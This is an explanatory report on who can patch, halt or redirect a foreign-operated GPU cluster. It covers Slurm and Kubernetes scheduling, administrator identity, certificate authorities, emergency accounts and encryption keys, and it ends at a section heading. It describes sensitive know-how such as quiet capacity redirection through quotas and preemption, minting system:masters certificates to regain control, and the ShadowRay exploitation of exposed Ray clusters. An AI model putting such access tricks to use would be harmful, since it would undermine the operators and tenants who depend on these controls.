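# Who can patch, halt or redirect a foreign-operated GPU cluster

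## What the control plane is and which parties share it

A GPU cluster is a large group of computers that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Most of the work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images that also suit the arithmetic of AI. The data centre that houses the computers supplies power, cooling, network lines and locked doors. The computers take their instructions over a network, so the people giving those instructions can be anywhere. A company can own a cluster in its own country that runs only the jobs a firm in another country allows.

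Who can change a foreign-operated GPU cluster's software, stop the cluster or give its capacity to someone else depends mostly on who controls its administrator accounts, secret keys, update servers and a handful of programs, and little on who legally owns it. Several parties in several countries usually share that control.

Control of a cluster matters more for AI work than for ordinary cloud computing. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, describes training large models as synchronised computation across thousands of chips that act as a single system. One job can fill a cluster, and stopping a few machines can stall the whole job. Cruzes also rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because it needs a site that already has the power, cooling and fast internal network. A customer who loses access to a cluster partway through a training run may therefore be unable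 to finish it elsewhere.

### Two planes and five layers

Engineers divide a GPU cluster into a data plane and a control plane. Both terms come from network routers, as Amazon Web Services explains in *Control planes and data planes*. A router's data plane moves data packets according to rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. In a GPU cluster, the data plane is the machines and networks that carry out the work. The control plane is the software and credentials used to decide what the cluster runs, for whom and in what configuration.

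Renting a virtual machine, a software-defined share of a physical computer, involves both the control plane and the data plane. According to AWS, the control plane finds a physical host with room, allocates a network connection, prepares storage, generates credentials and adds security rules. Once the machine is running, it belongs to the data plane. In *On building scalable control planes*, Van der Merwe (2026), who has built control planes at AWS for nearly fourteen years, compares the control plane to a thermostat because it measures the state of the world, compares that with a record of what should be true, and corrects the difference. The record is a database, and the critical step in any launch is adding a row that assigns machine Y to customer X, so whoever may write that row decides who has the machine.

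The means of control over a GPU cluster fall into five layers, from the job downwards:

1. The scheduler is the program that admits jobs, assigns them to GPUs and stops or moves them. Slurm and Kubernetes are two common ones.
2. Administrator identity consists of the accounts and login services that determine who may give orders to the scheduler and the servers.
3. Encryption keys make stored data and models readable. A party that withholds them can leave a tenant with working machines and nothing to run on them.
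4. Updates and firmware come next. Firmware is the low-level software inside the chips and circuit boards, and many machines accept a new version only if it carries a signature made with the vendor's secret signing key.
5. The building provides power, cooling and physical access. It is no part of the control plane, but everything above it depends on it.

Control over the cluster generally becomes harder to resist but less precise further down the list. For example, a scheduler can stop one user's job and leave others running, whereas a circuit breaker cuts power to everything on its circuit.

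### Patch, halt, redirect

Patching a cluster means changing its software or firmware. Halting it means stopping some or all of its work, or keeping work from starting. Redirecting it means giving its capacity to a different job, user or purpose. A party frequently has only some of these powers, though people often speak of "control" as if it included all three.

The company that runs the building can halt the whole cluster immediately by cutting the power. It cannot choose the next job, because it has no account on the scheduler, and the same administrators will still control the machines when the power comes back. A remote administrator can cancel one tenant's job and start another's, but cannot throw the breaker, replace a cable or keep anyone out of the hall. S&P Global writes in a report on computing and sovereignty, "Whoever controls the control plane controls the infrastructure." That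 is true of redirecting the cluster but not of halting it, which anyone with access to the electricity can do.

Patching is split between the chip vendor, which writes and signs the firmware, and the cluster's administrators, who decide whether to install it. Either can refuse, so a working patch normally needs both. The control plane has also concentrated the power to patch. Van der Merwe recalls that when his employer had to fix a security flaw across its servers in the early years, managers recruited the whole team, divided up the machines and assigned shifts. Software now does this job across millions of machines, so one set of credentials can change an entire fleet without the cooperation of a large team.

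Losing the control plane is also different from a halt. Van der Merwe's colleagues repeatedly told him that virtual machines already running must keep running whatever happens to the control plane. This property is called static stability. AWS's *Static stability* explains that the data plane keeps its existing state and continues working. Customers cannot launch anything new, but their current work continues. If a foreign administrator walked away, a cluster built on this principle would keep running at first but gradually lose capacity. Van der Merwe, whose first job was checking the health of servers, found that hosts and disks failed all the time and that the control plane made up for the losses. Without it, a synchronised training job would suffer from these failures sooner than a collection of independent websites would. Engineers also have to protect static stability, since by van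 der Merwe's account every new feature or dependency could break it. A cluster whose software must check in with a remote login or licence server may not have it at all.

### The parties, and an example

Suppose a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, in 2,000 servers of eight GPUs each, stands in country H, the host state. The site operator, a company from H, owns the machines and runs the building. The cluster operator, a firm from country V, administers the control plane from its own offices. The tenant, a company from country T, rents the capacity and runs its jobs on it. The vendors are the other firms that made the chips, servers and software and still issue updates for them. V is the cluster operator's home state. Each vendor also has a home state, which may be V or another country.

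The example cluster is small by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures sites in H100 equivalents, or multiples of the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100 chip. The largest site had 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, would reach 1.4 million. If the example cluster used H100s, it would have little more than one percent of that capacity.

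Real clusters split the roles in much the same way. At Sines in Portugal, Start Campus runs the data centre, the London company Nscale supplies the GPUs, and Microsoft is the customer. Nscale (2026) put the first building at over 12,600 GPUs and announced more than 66,000 newer ones from late 2027. Whether Nscale or Microsoft holds the administrator accounts depends on the service Nscale sells to Microsoft, not on who owns the GPUs, and such services differ a good deal. A merger document published by Norway's competition authority, Konkurransetilsynet (2025), describes how data centre companies that once provided floor space have begun to install GPUs themselves and rent them out over the internet by the hour. These companies therefore run a control plane as well as a building.

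In Abu Dhabi the division is by nationality. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the website of the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced that the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. The cluster was to form part of a larger campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power was reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported that the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target. Dispersing the machines does not by itself change who administers them.

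### How much capacity has a foreign operator

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to find out how common such arrangements are. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and turned to Google and industry databases when it returned nothing clear. They took no data directly from the AI summaries and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, some running and some only planned, with a combined investment of $360 billion. Few projects publish their number of GPUs, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE.

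| Nationality of operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (including projects inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment, and for more than half among projects labelled as AI. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53% of projects, which held 36% of the investment (bottom row). The American share of investment would stay at 48% if American firms ran none of those projects and reach 84% if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%.

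The foreign-operated share of investment is nearer 49% than the roughly 53% the paper reports. The paper adds the American and Chinese shares together, but most of the Chinese share is inside China, where those firms are not foreign. Chinese operators abroad account for only 1%. Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity, which they call a rough approximation. They start from an estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. This combines a market researcher's capacity figure with investment totals that include unbuilt projects.

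The definition of "operator" matters more than the arithmetic in working out who can patch, halt or redirect a cluster. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran a data centre's operations or provided cloud services. Their starting list of presumed operators includes Equinix, which mainly runs buildings where other companies keep their own machines; AWS and Microsoft, which run control planes; and Dell and VMware, which mostly sell hardware and software. They then checked each case and dropped companies that had supplied only equipment or finance. Even so, both the owner from H and the administrator from V in the example would qualify as operators, though their powers hardly overlap. The table doesn't distinguish an American company that holds the keys to the building from one that holds the root passwords. The numbers are therefore a fair first measure of how far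 a government's legal reach extends through its companies, but a poor measure of who controls the software.

### A legal claim and the ability to act

A state's legal reach rests mainly on two principles of international law. The territorial principle lets a state claim jurisdiction over conduct within its borders, or conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it claim jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. In the example, H has a territorial claim to the building, the machines and everyone who works on site, V has a claim on the cluster operator, and T has one on the tenant. All three claims can hold at once. S&P Global gives the everyday example of a server in Germany that can fall under US legal process because a US-headquartered company administers it. It adds that an individual administrator may answer to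 her country of citizenship or residence, wherever the system is. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China, among others, already have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. However, a state that can legally order a company to disclose data may have no law that lets it order a job stopped, and vice versa.

A claim of jurisdiction gives a state grounds for an order, but someone still has to carry it out. Richardson and colleagues write that whether this happens depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Cruzes draws a similar line between legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to do about it, and do it.

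Suppose that V orders its firm to stop serving the tenant from T. The firm's staff can cancel the tenant's jobs remotely, so V doesn't need police in H. H objects, and its law applies fully to the building. Its officers can enter the hall, and the owner can keep the power and cooling on. But none of this gives anyone an administrator account, so the tenant's jobs stay off until the firm relents or somebody rebuilds the control plane. H's one quick option is to order the owner to cut the outside network link before the firm acts. The firm would then still be bound by V's order but unable to carry it out, and nobody in H could fully administer the cluster.

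Stark and Wilkie (2026), in *Sovereign 2.0*, base their definition of sovereignty on this gap. They argue that a system's location matters less than who can administer it, approve changes, hold its keys and recover it, since a platform can keep its entire data plane at home and still depend on a support team abroad. Their main example is the 2026 drone strikes that damaged AWS facilities in the UAE and Bahrain. The attackers halted machines without credentials, but recovery required them and raised the question of who had the authority to reroute traffic, approve privileged changes or call in emergency help from the supplier. Under Stark and Wilkie's demanding test, no single provider, state or support chain should be able to dictate the outcome alone. The example cluster fails because the firm from V can lock out the tenant and the owner in H can cut the power, each without asking anyone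 in the other country. The paper offers a framework but no measurements, so it cannot show how many other systems would fail.

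## How the scheduler admits, stops and moves work

The firm from V can lock out the tenant because its staff hold the accounts and files that determine what the scheduler accepts. Slurm and Kubernetes keep those accounts and files in different places. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, where many users queue for the same machines. Operators usually add other programs to Kubernetes, which comes from web services, before using it for training. To see who could interfere and when, suppose an engineer at T wants to train a model on all 2,000 servers for two months.

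### A training job in Slurm

The engineer logs in to a shared machine called a login node and submits a script that asks for 2,000 servers. The script goes to the controller, the program that keeps the queue and assigns the servers. The controller uses a secret key to verify who sent the script, according to *Authentication Plugins*, a manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. The accounting database and every server hold a copy of the same key and also use it to verify the sender of each message.

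SchedMD's administrator guide, which Debian distributes with Slurm 25.11, warns that users with root access (unrestricted rights) on a machine that submits jobs could read this key and use it to run jobs as root on the cluster. V's staff would normally keep root access to themselves. But copies of the key are on 2,000 servers in H, so V controls it less completely than it would a password kept at its own offices.

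The accounting database holds records called associations, each of which ties a user to an account on a particular cluster. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes optional settings that make Slurm refuse any job without a valid association, or hold each account to a limit. With these settings on, V's staff can shut out T's engineer at once by deleting one record. Without them, who may run jobs depends on the policies in the cluster's own configuration.

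A job that passes these checks waits in the queue. Slurm can take jobs in order of arrival or rank them by factors such as age, size and each group's fair share. An administrator can hold a job in the queue indefinitely by setting its priority to zero. The configuration file also divides the servers into partitions, which are separate queues with their own permitted users and limits. An administrator can "drain" a server, so that it finishes its current work and accepts no more.

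Once enough servers are free, the controller allocates them and issues a signed credential for the work. A Slurm program on each server checks the credential and starts the engineer's processes. That program runs as root and can kill the processes on request.

SchedMD's *User Permissions* sets out three privileged roles. The last row of the table adds the people who administer the controller machine itself.

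| Role | Power to refuse or stop work | Power to redirect capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator of one account | Cancels or requeues that account's jobs and manages its users | Changes limits within the account, but not above those of the parent account |
| Operator | Removes any user or account | Changes any limit and reserves servers for chosen users |
| Admin | Does everything an Operator can, and changes anything on the controller as if root | The same |
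| Root on the controller machine | Stops the controller or replaces its configuration | Rewrites partitions, priorities and permitted users |

T might ask to be coordinator of its own account, which would let it manage its staff and jobs without asking V. This would not protect T from V, whose Operators set the parent account's limits and can revoke the role.

### The same job in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs in packages called containers and manages them in small groups called pods. The engineer's job might become 2,000 pods, one for each server. She sends a description of them to the API server, the program that receives requests from users and from other parts of Kubernetes. The API server checks her credentials and whether her role allows the request, then applies admission checks, such as a GPU quota, that can reject or alter it. The hosting company VEXXHOST, in an article published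 by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the Kubernetes project, recommends admission checks for keeping work on machines in an approved jurisdiction. Whoever writes the rules can use the same checks to turn away T.

The API server stores accepted requests in a database called etcd. The scheduler picks a server for each pod and records its choice in etcd through the API server. The kubelet, an agent on the chosen server, reads the assignment and starts the pod's containers. If somebody deletes the pod's record, the kubelet stops the containers. As with van der Merwe's database row, anyone with permission to write the record can control what the machine runs.

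Two kinds of access override everything else. The cluster-admin role allows any action on any object in the cluster, including changes to roles and admission rules. Write access to etcd, the cluster's database, is broader still, because direct changes bypass the API server's checks and audit log. A firm that only hosts or backs up etcd for someone else may therefore have more power over the cluster than its job suggests.

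A control plane of its own gives the tenant only limited independence from the operator of the underlying cluster. Another CNCF article recommends "tenant clusters", each with its own API server, scheduler and database, running as pods on a shared underlying cluster. T could then be cluster-admin of its own tenant cluster and set its own admission rules. Even by the article's account, this leaves the legal position of the underlying cluster's operator unchanged. That operator can also stop the pods that make up T's control plane.

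Slurm can run on Kubernetes. Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky*, published in November 2026, describes a tested installation on Microsoft's cloud that uses Slinky, SchedMD's software for combining the two systems. Kubernetes places and maintains the pods that contain Slurm's controller and workers, and Slurm assigns jobs to those workers. A Kubernetes administrator abroad could therefore remove every worker, even if the tenant held Slurm's Admin role.

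### When the control plane stops

Jobs already running under Slurm do not normally need its controller. SchedMD's *Upgrade Guide* says that when administrators take the controller down for an upgrade, it accepts no new jobs and starts none from the queue, but existing jobs continue unless a timeout expires. A customer's 2020 bug report to SchedMD describes an unplanned switch to a backup controller that took longer than usual. One job failed because it needed to contact the controller to start its next piece of work, but other jobs, which did not need the controller at that moment, kept running.

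Kubernetes behaves similarly. Without the API server, containers keep running and a kubelet can restart a crashed container on its own server, but nothing moves work off a server that has died. *MoFa*, a 2025 paper on modelling the performance of large training runs, likewise separates the two kinds of failure, assigning crashed processes to the training software and failed servers to Kubernetes.

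Servers fail often in a large training run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. They attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. At that rate, the 2,000 servers of the example cluster would suffer

2.3 × 2 = 4.6 interruptions a day, or one every 24 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 5.2 hours.

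If interruptions arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a full day without one is e^(−4.6), or about 1%. Static stability therefore keeps T's job running after the control plane stops, but probably only until the first failure, a few hours later.

Other published rates are higher. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. It also cites Meta's earlier Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. Across the three rates, the example cluster would have between 4.6 and 9.8 interruptions a day, though the highest rate is based on only 17 failures. Larger clusters may be interrupted more often than their size alone would predict. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between interruptions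 at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up their rate for the smaller job would give about 50 minutes.

When the control plane is working, a failure delays training by minutes. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one. In the simplest restart that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requests a new set, which can take up to five minutes. If no scheduler is available to assign the new GPUs, the job does not restart.

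A tenant can prepare for this by holding spare servers inside its own allocation, as Meta does to speed up recovery. Forty spares, or 2% of the example cluster, would last about 11 days if every hardware interruption took one server out of service (78% of 4.6 interruptions a day is 3.6). They might last longer, since rebooting repairs some faults. The job would also need a way to restart itself, because Slurm's controller ordinarily issues the credential for each new step of a job. An optional program called the step manager can take over managing the steps.

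Meta's newer method divides the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so one failure stops only one group. At around 98,000 GPUs, it raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. It would also let training continue for longer without the scheduler, but not much longer on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. With four groups of 4,000 GPUs and no replacements, the last group would fail after 1.8 days on average, compared with 5.2 hours for a single synchronised job.

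Someone in H could try to start a replacement controller. Slurm supports backup controllers, but they must share the directory where the main controller saves the state of every job. According to the guide that Debian distributes, a controller without access to this directory will cancel all queued and running jobs when it starts. Someone who had root access but no copy of the directory could therefore cancel the jobs while trying to keep them running.

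### Priorities, quotas and quiet redirection

The operator from V can take capacity away from T's job without cancelling it, by changing a priority or a limit. The change looks like routine administration, and the tenant may mistake the lost capacity for a shortage.

Preemption lets a more important job displace a less important one. It is off by default in Slurm, and an operator must restart Slurm's programs to turn it on. The operator can then change how partitions rank by editing a number and reloading the configuration, according to SchedMD's *Preemption*. When a job from a higher-ranked partition needs servers, Slurm can suspend the lower-ranked job, cancel it or return it to the queue. The default grace period is zero seconds, so a preempted job loses any work done since its last checkpoint.

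Shared clusters use preemption openly. On the cluster at DESY, a German physics research centre, jobs in the xfel-op partition can terminate those in xfel-sim, which can terminate those in xfel-guest. All three can terminate jobs in the general partitions. Ai2, an American research institute, describes in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) how it uses time budgets, fair shares and time-slicing to favour the research it considers most valuable. Somebody has to decide which research that is, and on a foreign-operated cluster the same settings let a foreign firm rank its customers.

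Lowering a quota takes longer to work but is less conspicuous. A lower limit generally doesn't stop a job that is already running, though in Slurm this depends on the settings. By default, Slurm can kill a job partway through if it uses up its account's allotted machine time. With the "safe" option, Slurm starts only jobs that can finish within the allotment and lets them run to completion. In Kubernetes, a lower quota affects only new pods. But a large training job has to request machines repeatedly. If T's job returns to the queue after each failure, the new limit applies at the next one, on average within 5.2 hours at Meta's failure rate. V's staff could cut T's limit from 2,000 servers to 1,000 in the morning and have half the cluster for another customer by the evening, without stopping any jobs themselves.

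T's engineer would see a job that no longer starts. Slurm can show why a job is waiting, but an operator can hide other users' jobs from ordinary accounts, so she might learn that she had reached a limit without learning who now had the servers. A contract that promises T a certain capacity therefore needs to give T access to a record of changes to limits and priorities, not just a promise that the operator won't cancel its jobs.

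Outsiders with no right to use a GPU cluster have also redirected its work. *ShadowRay* (Oligo Security, 2024) documents a campaign against Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray's developer, Anyscale, had designed it for use inside a trusted network, but owners had left its job interface open to the internet. The interface accepted jobs without a login, so anyone who could reach it could run any program on the cluster. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, many of them mining cryptocurrency for the intruders, even though the owners still had their buildings, machines and legal title. Oligo reported a second campaign in November 2025.

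### Where the scheduler runs

V's firm might run the controller on a machine in the hall and log in from abroad, or run it in its own country and provide scheduling as a service. The tenant would notice little difference until the link between the countries failed.

If the controller is local, the cluster keeps admitting jobs and replacing failed servers after the link fails. T's training run can continue for as long as the hardware and spare parts last, although nobody in H may have an account that can change anything. If the controller is abroad, the servers lose contact with it. Running processes continue, but the first hardware failure ends a synchronised job. SchedMD also warns that the controller may mark servers as down and kill their jobs if they don't respond for too long, and the sample configuration in the administrator guide sets the limit at 300 seconds. A ten-minute link failure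 could therefore end a tenant's job even though its processes were still running.

Slurm also permits a mixed arrangement, with the controller in H and the accounting database in V. One database can serve clusters in many places, so a firm that runs several clusters has good reason to keep it at headquarters. If the database stops responding, the controller uses its last copy of the accounts and limits, as SchedMD explains, but a controller starting for the first time has no such copy. Even when the link is working, H has less control than the controller's location suggests, because the database in V records who is an Admin, and an Admin can change anything on the controller.

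Local hosting still has some value to H because it keeps the saved state, the configuration and the shared key on machines inside the country, where a court order or a step-in right (a right to take over operation) can reach them. Someone with lawful access and the necessary skill would have far more to work with than if those files were abroad.

### Clusters that pull their configuration from a repository

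Many operators now configure clusters by editing files instead of typing commands. The files describe each cluster and are kept in a repository, a shared store that records every change. A program inside the cluster, such as Argo CD or Flux, regularly fetches the description and adjusts the cluster to match. Engineers call this GitOps, after Git, the software that tracks the changes. To alter a quota, an engineer proposes a change to a file and a colleague approves it.

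Each cluster fetches and applies its own configuration, which VEXXHOST's article for the CNCF presents as an advantage because no central control plane is necessary. If the link fails, the cluster keeps its latest configuration and its local scheduler goes on working. While the link is up, authority is still central, because anyone who can approve a change to the repository can direct every cluster that follows it, even without an account on any server in H. So can anyone who administers the repository and can change the approval rules.

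GitOps can also override local staff, because operators often set these programs to undo any change that does not appear in the repository. If the owner in H obtained an administrator account and restored T's quota by hand, the program could reverse the change within minutes. To keep the change, the owner would have to suspend the program or point it at a different repository, and both require broad rights inside the cluster.

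The approval step is nonetheless the most promising feature of the system for a host state or tenant. If someone from either had to approve each change, they would have a say before it took effect. The history of changes would also give them the record of quotas and priorities that an ordinary Slurm tenant lacks. The other CNCF article proposes using this history to show why a tenant's data is in a particular jurisdiction. It also calls for separate audit logs, which are necessary because someone with cluster-admin rights can still bypass the repository and give a command directly. That command would appear only in the cluster's own logs.

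### Whether open source removes the dependence

Slurm and Kubernetes are both open source, so anyone may read, run and modify their code. NVIDIA's purchase of SchedMD, Slurm's main developer, tested whether this means a host state need not worry about who makes the scheduler.

On 15 December 2025, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had acquired SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, a scheduler that also runs on competitors' chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025) reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms and that SchedMD had several hundred customers, including government agencies. NVIDIA said that more than half of the world's hundred fastest supercomputers use Slurm. It promised to keep supporting SchedMD's customers and to keep developing and distributing Slurm as open-source,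 "vendor-neutral" software.

The licence protects users better than the promise does. As The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD* notes, Slurm is under the GPL, which lets anyone use and change the code, and redistribute it under the same terms. NVIDIA cannot withdraw the copies people already have. If it neglected other makers' hardware or ended public releases, another group could continue developing Slurm from the last public version.

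Such a group would need people who know the code well, and NVIDIA now employs many of them. Each major version of Slurm receives fixes for 18 months. A cluster on the November 2026 version can expect them until May 2028, after which its operator must upgrade, pay someone else to repair flaws or leave them unfixed. A new version accepts data only from the three major versions before it, so an operator that has fallen further behind has to upgrade in several steps.

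NVIDIA has so far opened more of its scheduling software. NVIDIA (2026) open-sourced all of Run:ai, its program for sharing GPUs among AI jobs, on 13 October. On 10 November, NVIDIA (2026) announced NVKE and NVKR, two open-source projects for building and running Kubernetes services on GPU clusters. Kerner (2026), in *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure*, reported that NVIDIA does not intend them to replace the mainstream versions of Kubernetes. SchedMD has kept to its schedule of two major Slurm versions a year and lists one for May 2027. None of this suggests that NVIDIA is closing Slurm, but a single American company now makes the GPUs and maintains several of the programs that allocate them. Customers who want early support for its newest chips have a reason to stay with its versions.

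For T and H, who runs this copy of Slurm matters more than who developed it. The licence lets T install Slurm on machines it controls and hire anyone to maintain it, but doesn't give T an Admin record in V's database, a copy of the shared key or a vote on changes to V's repository. Open source makes the cluster operator easier to replace, because a new operator can use the same software and T's scripts will still work. V's staff decide what runs until another operator replaces them.

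## Administrator identity and encryption keys

Slurm's Admin records and Kubernetes' cluster-admin role both belong to named accounts, and the cluster usually relies on a separate system to verify who is using each account. Whoever runs that system can add or remove administrators without changing the scheduler. A tenant can keep encryption keys entirely inaccessible to the operator, but the keys give the tenant much less power over the cluster than an administrator account would.

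### An administrator's login

Suppose an administrator at the firm from V wants to lower T's quota on a Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes stores no accounts for human users, as Kubernetes' *Authenticating* explains, so she has to bring proof of her identity from elsewhere. Her login and command take six steps:

1. She signs in to an identity provider, a service such as Microsoft Entra ID that holds her firm's staff accounts and checks her password and security key.
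2. The identity provider issues a token, a short text containing her name, her groups, the cluster it is for and an expiry time. The provider signs it with a secret key.
3. Her command-line tool sends the token to the cluster's API server together with her command.
4. The API server checks the signature against the provider's public key and makes sure the token hasn't expired.
5. The API server looks up the roles that the cluster gives to her name and groups, and decides whether they allow the command.
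6. If they do, it carries out the command. If the operator has turned on audit logging, it also records who gave the command and when.

The API server doesn't check each command with the identity provider, because the token contains all the information it needs. Nobody can cancel a token once it is issued, so Kubernetes recommends tokens that last only a few minutes. If V's firm disables her account at the identity provider, she loses access within minutes on every cluster that accepts the provider's tokens. Deleting her role on one cluster takes effect immediately, but only on that cluster. Slurm works in much the same way, since its Admin records refer to ordinary Linux accounts, which large sites commonly take from a central directory.

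A cluster can trust more than one identity provider. V's firm could list both its own provider and one run by the owner in H, and each company would then authenticate its own staff. V's firm could no longer disable the accounts of the owner's staff, but it could still delete their roles or remove the owner's provider from the configuration.

### The accounts and keys above the administrators

Large clouds arrange customers' accounts in a hierarchy. On AWS, a company can group its accounts into an organisation with one management account and any number of member accounts. Each member account has a root user, which by default can do anything inside that account. But the management account can delete the root users' passwords and access keys, according to AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts*, and new member accounts start without either. AWS's *Best practices for the management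 account* adds that an organisation's policies can restrict everyone in the member accounts but never the management account. Organisations created through AWS's web console since 10 July 2026 also start with a policy that stops member accounts from leaving or closing without approval.

AWS recommends these settings because forgotten root passwords give intruders a way in, and an account that leaves the organisation unexpectedly can disrupt billing and security. But if V's firm gave H's staff a member account with full rights, the firm could still withdraw those rights with a few commands, and H's staff could not take the account out of the organisation. AWS also has control over the management account, because it runs the account system.

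A self-managed Kubernetes cluster needs no management account, but it does have a certificate authority (CA), a secret key whose signature the cluster trusts. Besides tokens, the API server accepts any valid certificate signed with the CA key, and it takes the user's name and groups from the certificate. Whoever holds the key can therefore issue a certificate for any user and any group, as freeCodeCamp points out. Members of one group, system:masters, bypass all the cluster's permission checks, and Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that removing roles cannot take away their access. Kubernetes 1.36 also has no way to revoke their certificates before they expire.

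This makes it hard to be sure that a former administrator has lost access. Someone with the CA key could have issued herself a certificate months before her firm disabled her account. So besides changing passwords, a new operator would have to replace the CA and reissue the certificates that the 2,000 servers in the example use to identify themselves to the API server.

Many organisations also have emergency accounts, which they use only when normal logins fail. Microsoft advises Entra ID customers to keep at least two in case, for example, the phone network is down or the last top-level administrator has left. These accounts hold the highest role permanently, don't depend on any other identity provider and are exempt from rules that could block a login. Microsoft recommends that customers store the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, set an alert for every use and test the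 accounts at least every 90 days. The Kubernetes equivalent is a certificate in the system:masters group, which the Kubernetes project says administrators should use only in emergencies. Some clusters create such a certificate by default, according to Tenable's *5.1.7 Avoid use of system:masters group*.

### How V's firm could remove H's staff

Suppose the owner in H employs ten engineers who have run the example cluster day to day for a year. V's firm gave them the cluster-admin role, so they can do anything through the API server that its own staff can. After a dispute between the two companies, the firm disables the engineers' accounts at its identity provider and deletes their roles. Within minutes, none of them can send commands to the cluster, even if they are standing next to it.

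The engineers could try to act first by deleting the roles of V's staff, which a cluster-admin can do. But V's firm still has the CA key, so it could issue itself a system:masters certificate, restore its own roles and remove the engineers. If the cluster takes its configuration from a repository in V, the firm may not have to log in, because the program that applies that configuration would restore the deleted roles.

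Stark and Wilkie list control of privileged accounts and control of certificate authorities as separate requirements for sovereignty. The example supports listing them separately, because H's engineers had privileged accounts but could not keep them without control of the certificate authority.

An emergency account would help H only if V's firm could not cancel it. An account at V's identity provider would not help, because the firm's top-level administrators can delete it. Microsoft recommends emergency accounts for organisations that lock themselves out by accident, and those accounts belong to the same Entra organisation as the accounts they back up.

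A system:masters certificate in a safe in H would be much more useful. It works without the identity provider, and V's firm cannot cancel it by changing roles. The engineers could use it to log in after their dismissal, delete the firm's roles and decide which jobs run. But if V's firm had root access to the machines that run the API server, it could still replace the CA or block the connection. If those machines were in V, the firm could refuse to let the engineers connect. If they were in H, the engineers could cut the outside network link before logging in, and the firm could not interfere. The certificate is therefore most useful to a party that also has physical access to the control plane's machines.

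The certificate must also be valid when H needs it. Kubernetes recommends that certificates expire within three years, so H would depend on V's firm to renew it. V's firm might well refuse to issue even the first certificate, since its holder could take over the cluster at any time and read passwords that T's jobs store there. Requiring several people to approve use of the certificate would reduce this risk.

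### Who holds the encryption keys

Cloud providers usually protect stored data with two levels of keys, a method known as envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the disk, and a key-encryption key encrypts the data key. The provider stores the encrypted data key alongside the data. To open the disk, the cloud sends the encrypted data key to the system that holds the key-encryption key. That system decrypts the data key and sends it back without handling the contents of the disk.

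There are three common arrangements for the key-encryption key:

| Arrangement | Where the key is | Who can refuse to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | In the provider's systems | The provider |
| Customer-managed | In the provider's key service, with permissions the customer sets | The customer or the provider |
| External key management | In a system outside the provider's cloud, run by the customer or a company it chooses | The key holder or the provider |

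New AWS services use provider-held keys by default, according to AWS. With a customer-managed key, the customer can set permissions and disable the key, but it is still in the provider's hardware, so the customer relies on the provider to respect those settings.

With external key management, the provider never has the key and must ask for each operation that uses it. AWS's *External key stores* describes how AWS encrypts the data key with its own key, then sends the result to the customer's key manager for a second layer of encryption, so that neither side can decrypt it alone. Google Cloud uses a similar double layer, and can also attach a code to each request that gives the reason for it. The customer can set its key manager to refuse requests made for certain reasons, but Google chooses the code, so the customer has to trust that it is accurate.

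Someone other than the tenant can hold the key. Google offers a version in which a partner company runs the key manager for the customer. If T chose a partner from H, a company under H's law could halt T's work without anyone entering the building.

Distance can limit the choice of key holder. AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its cloud and the key manager, or 17.5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the key manager can be at most 3,500 kilometres away, and less in practice because cables are not straight and equipment adds delay. A tenant on another continent might have to put its key manager near H, or in H, where a court could reach it. AWS also warns that for most customers the extra work and greater risk of outages will outweigh the security benefits.

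### What happens when the key holder refuses

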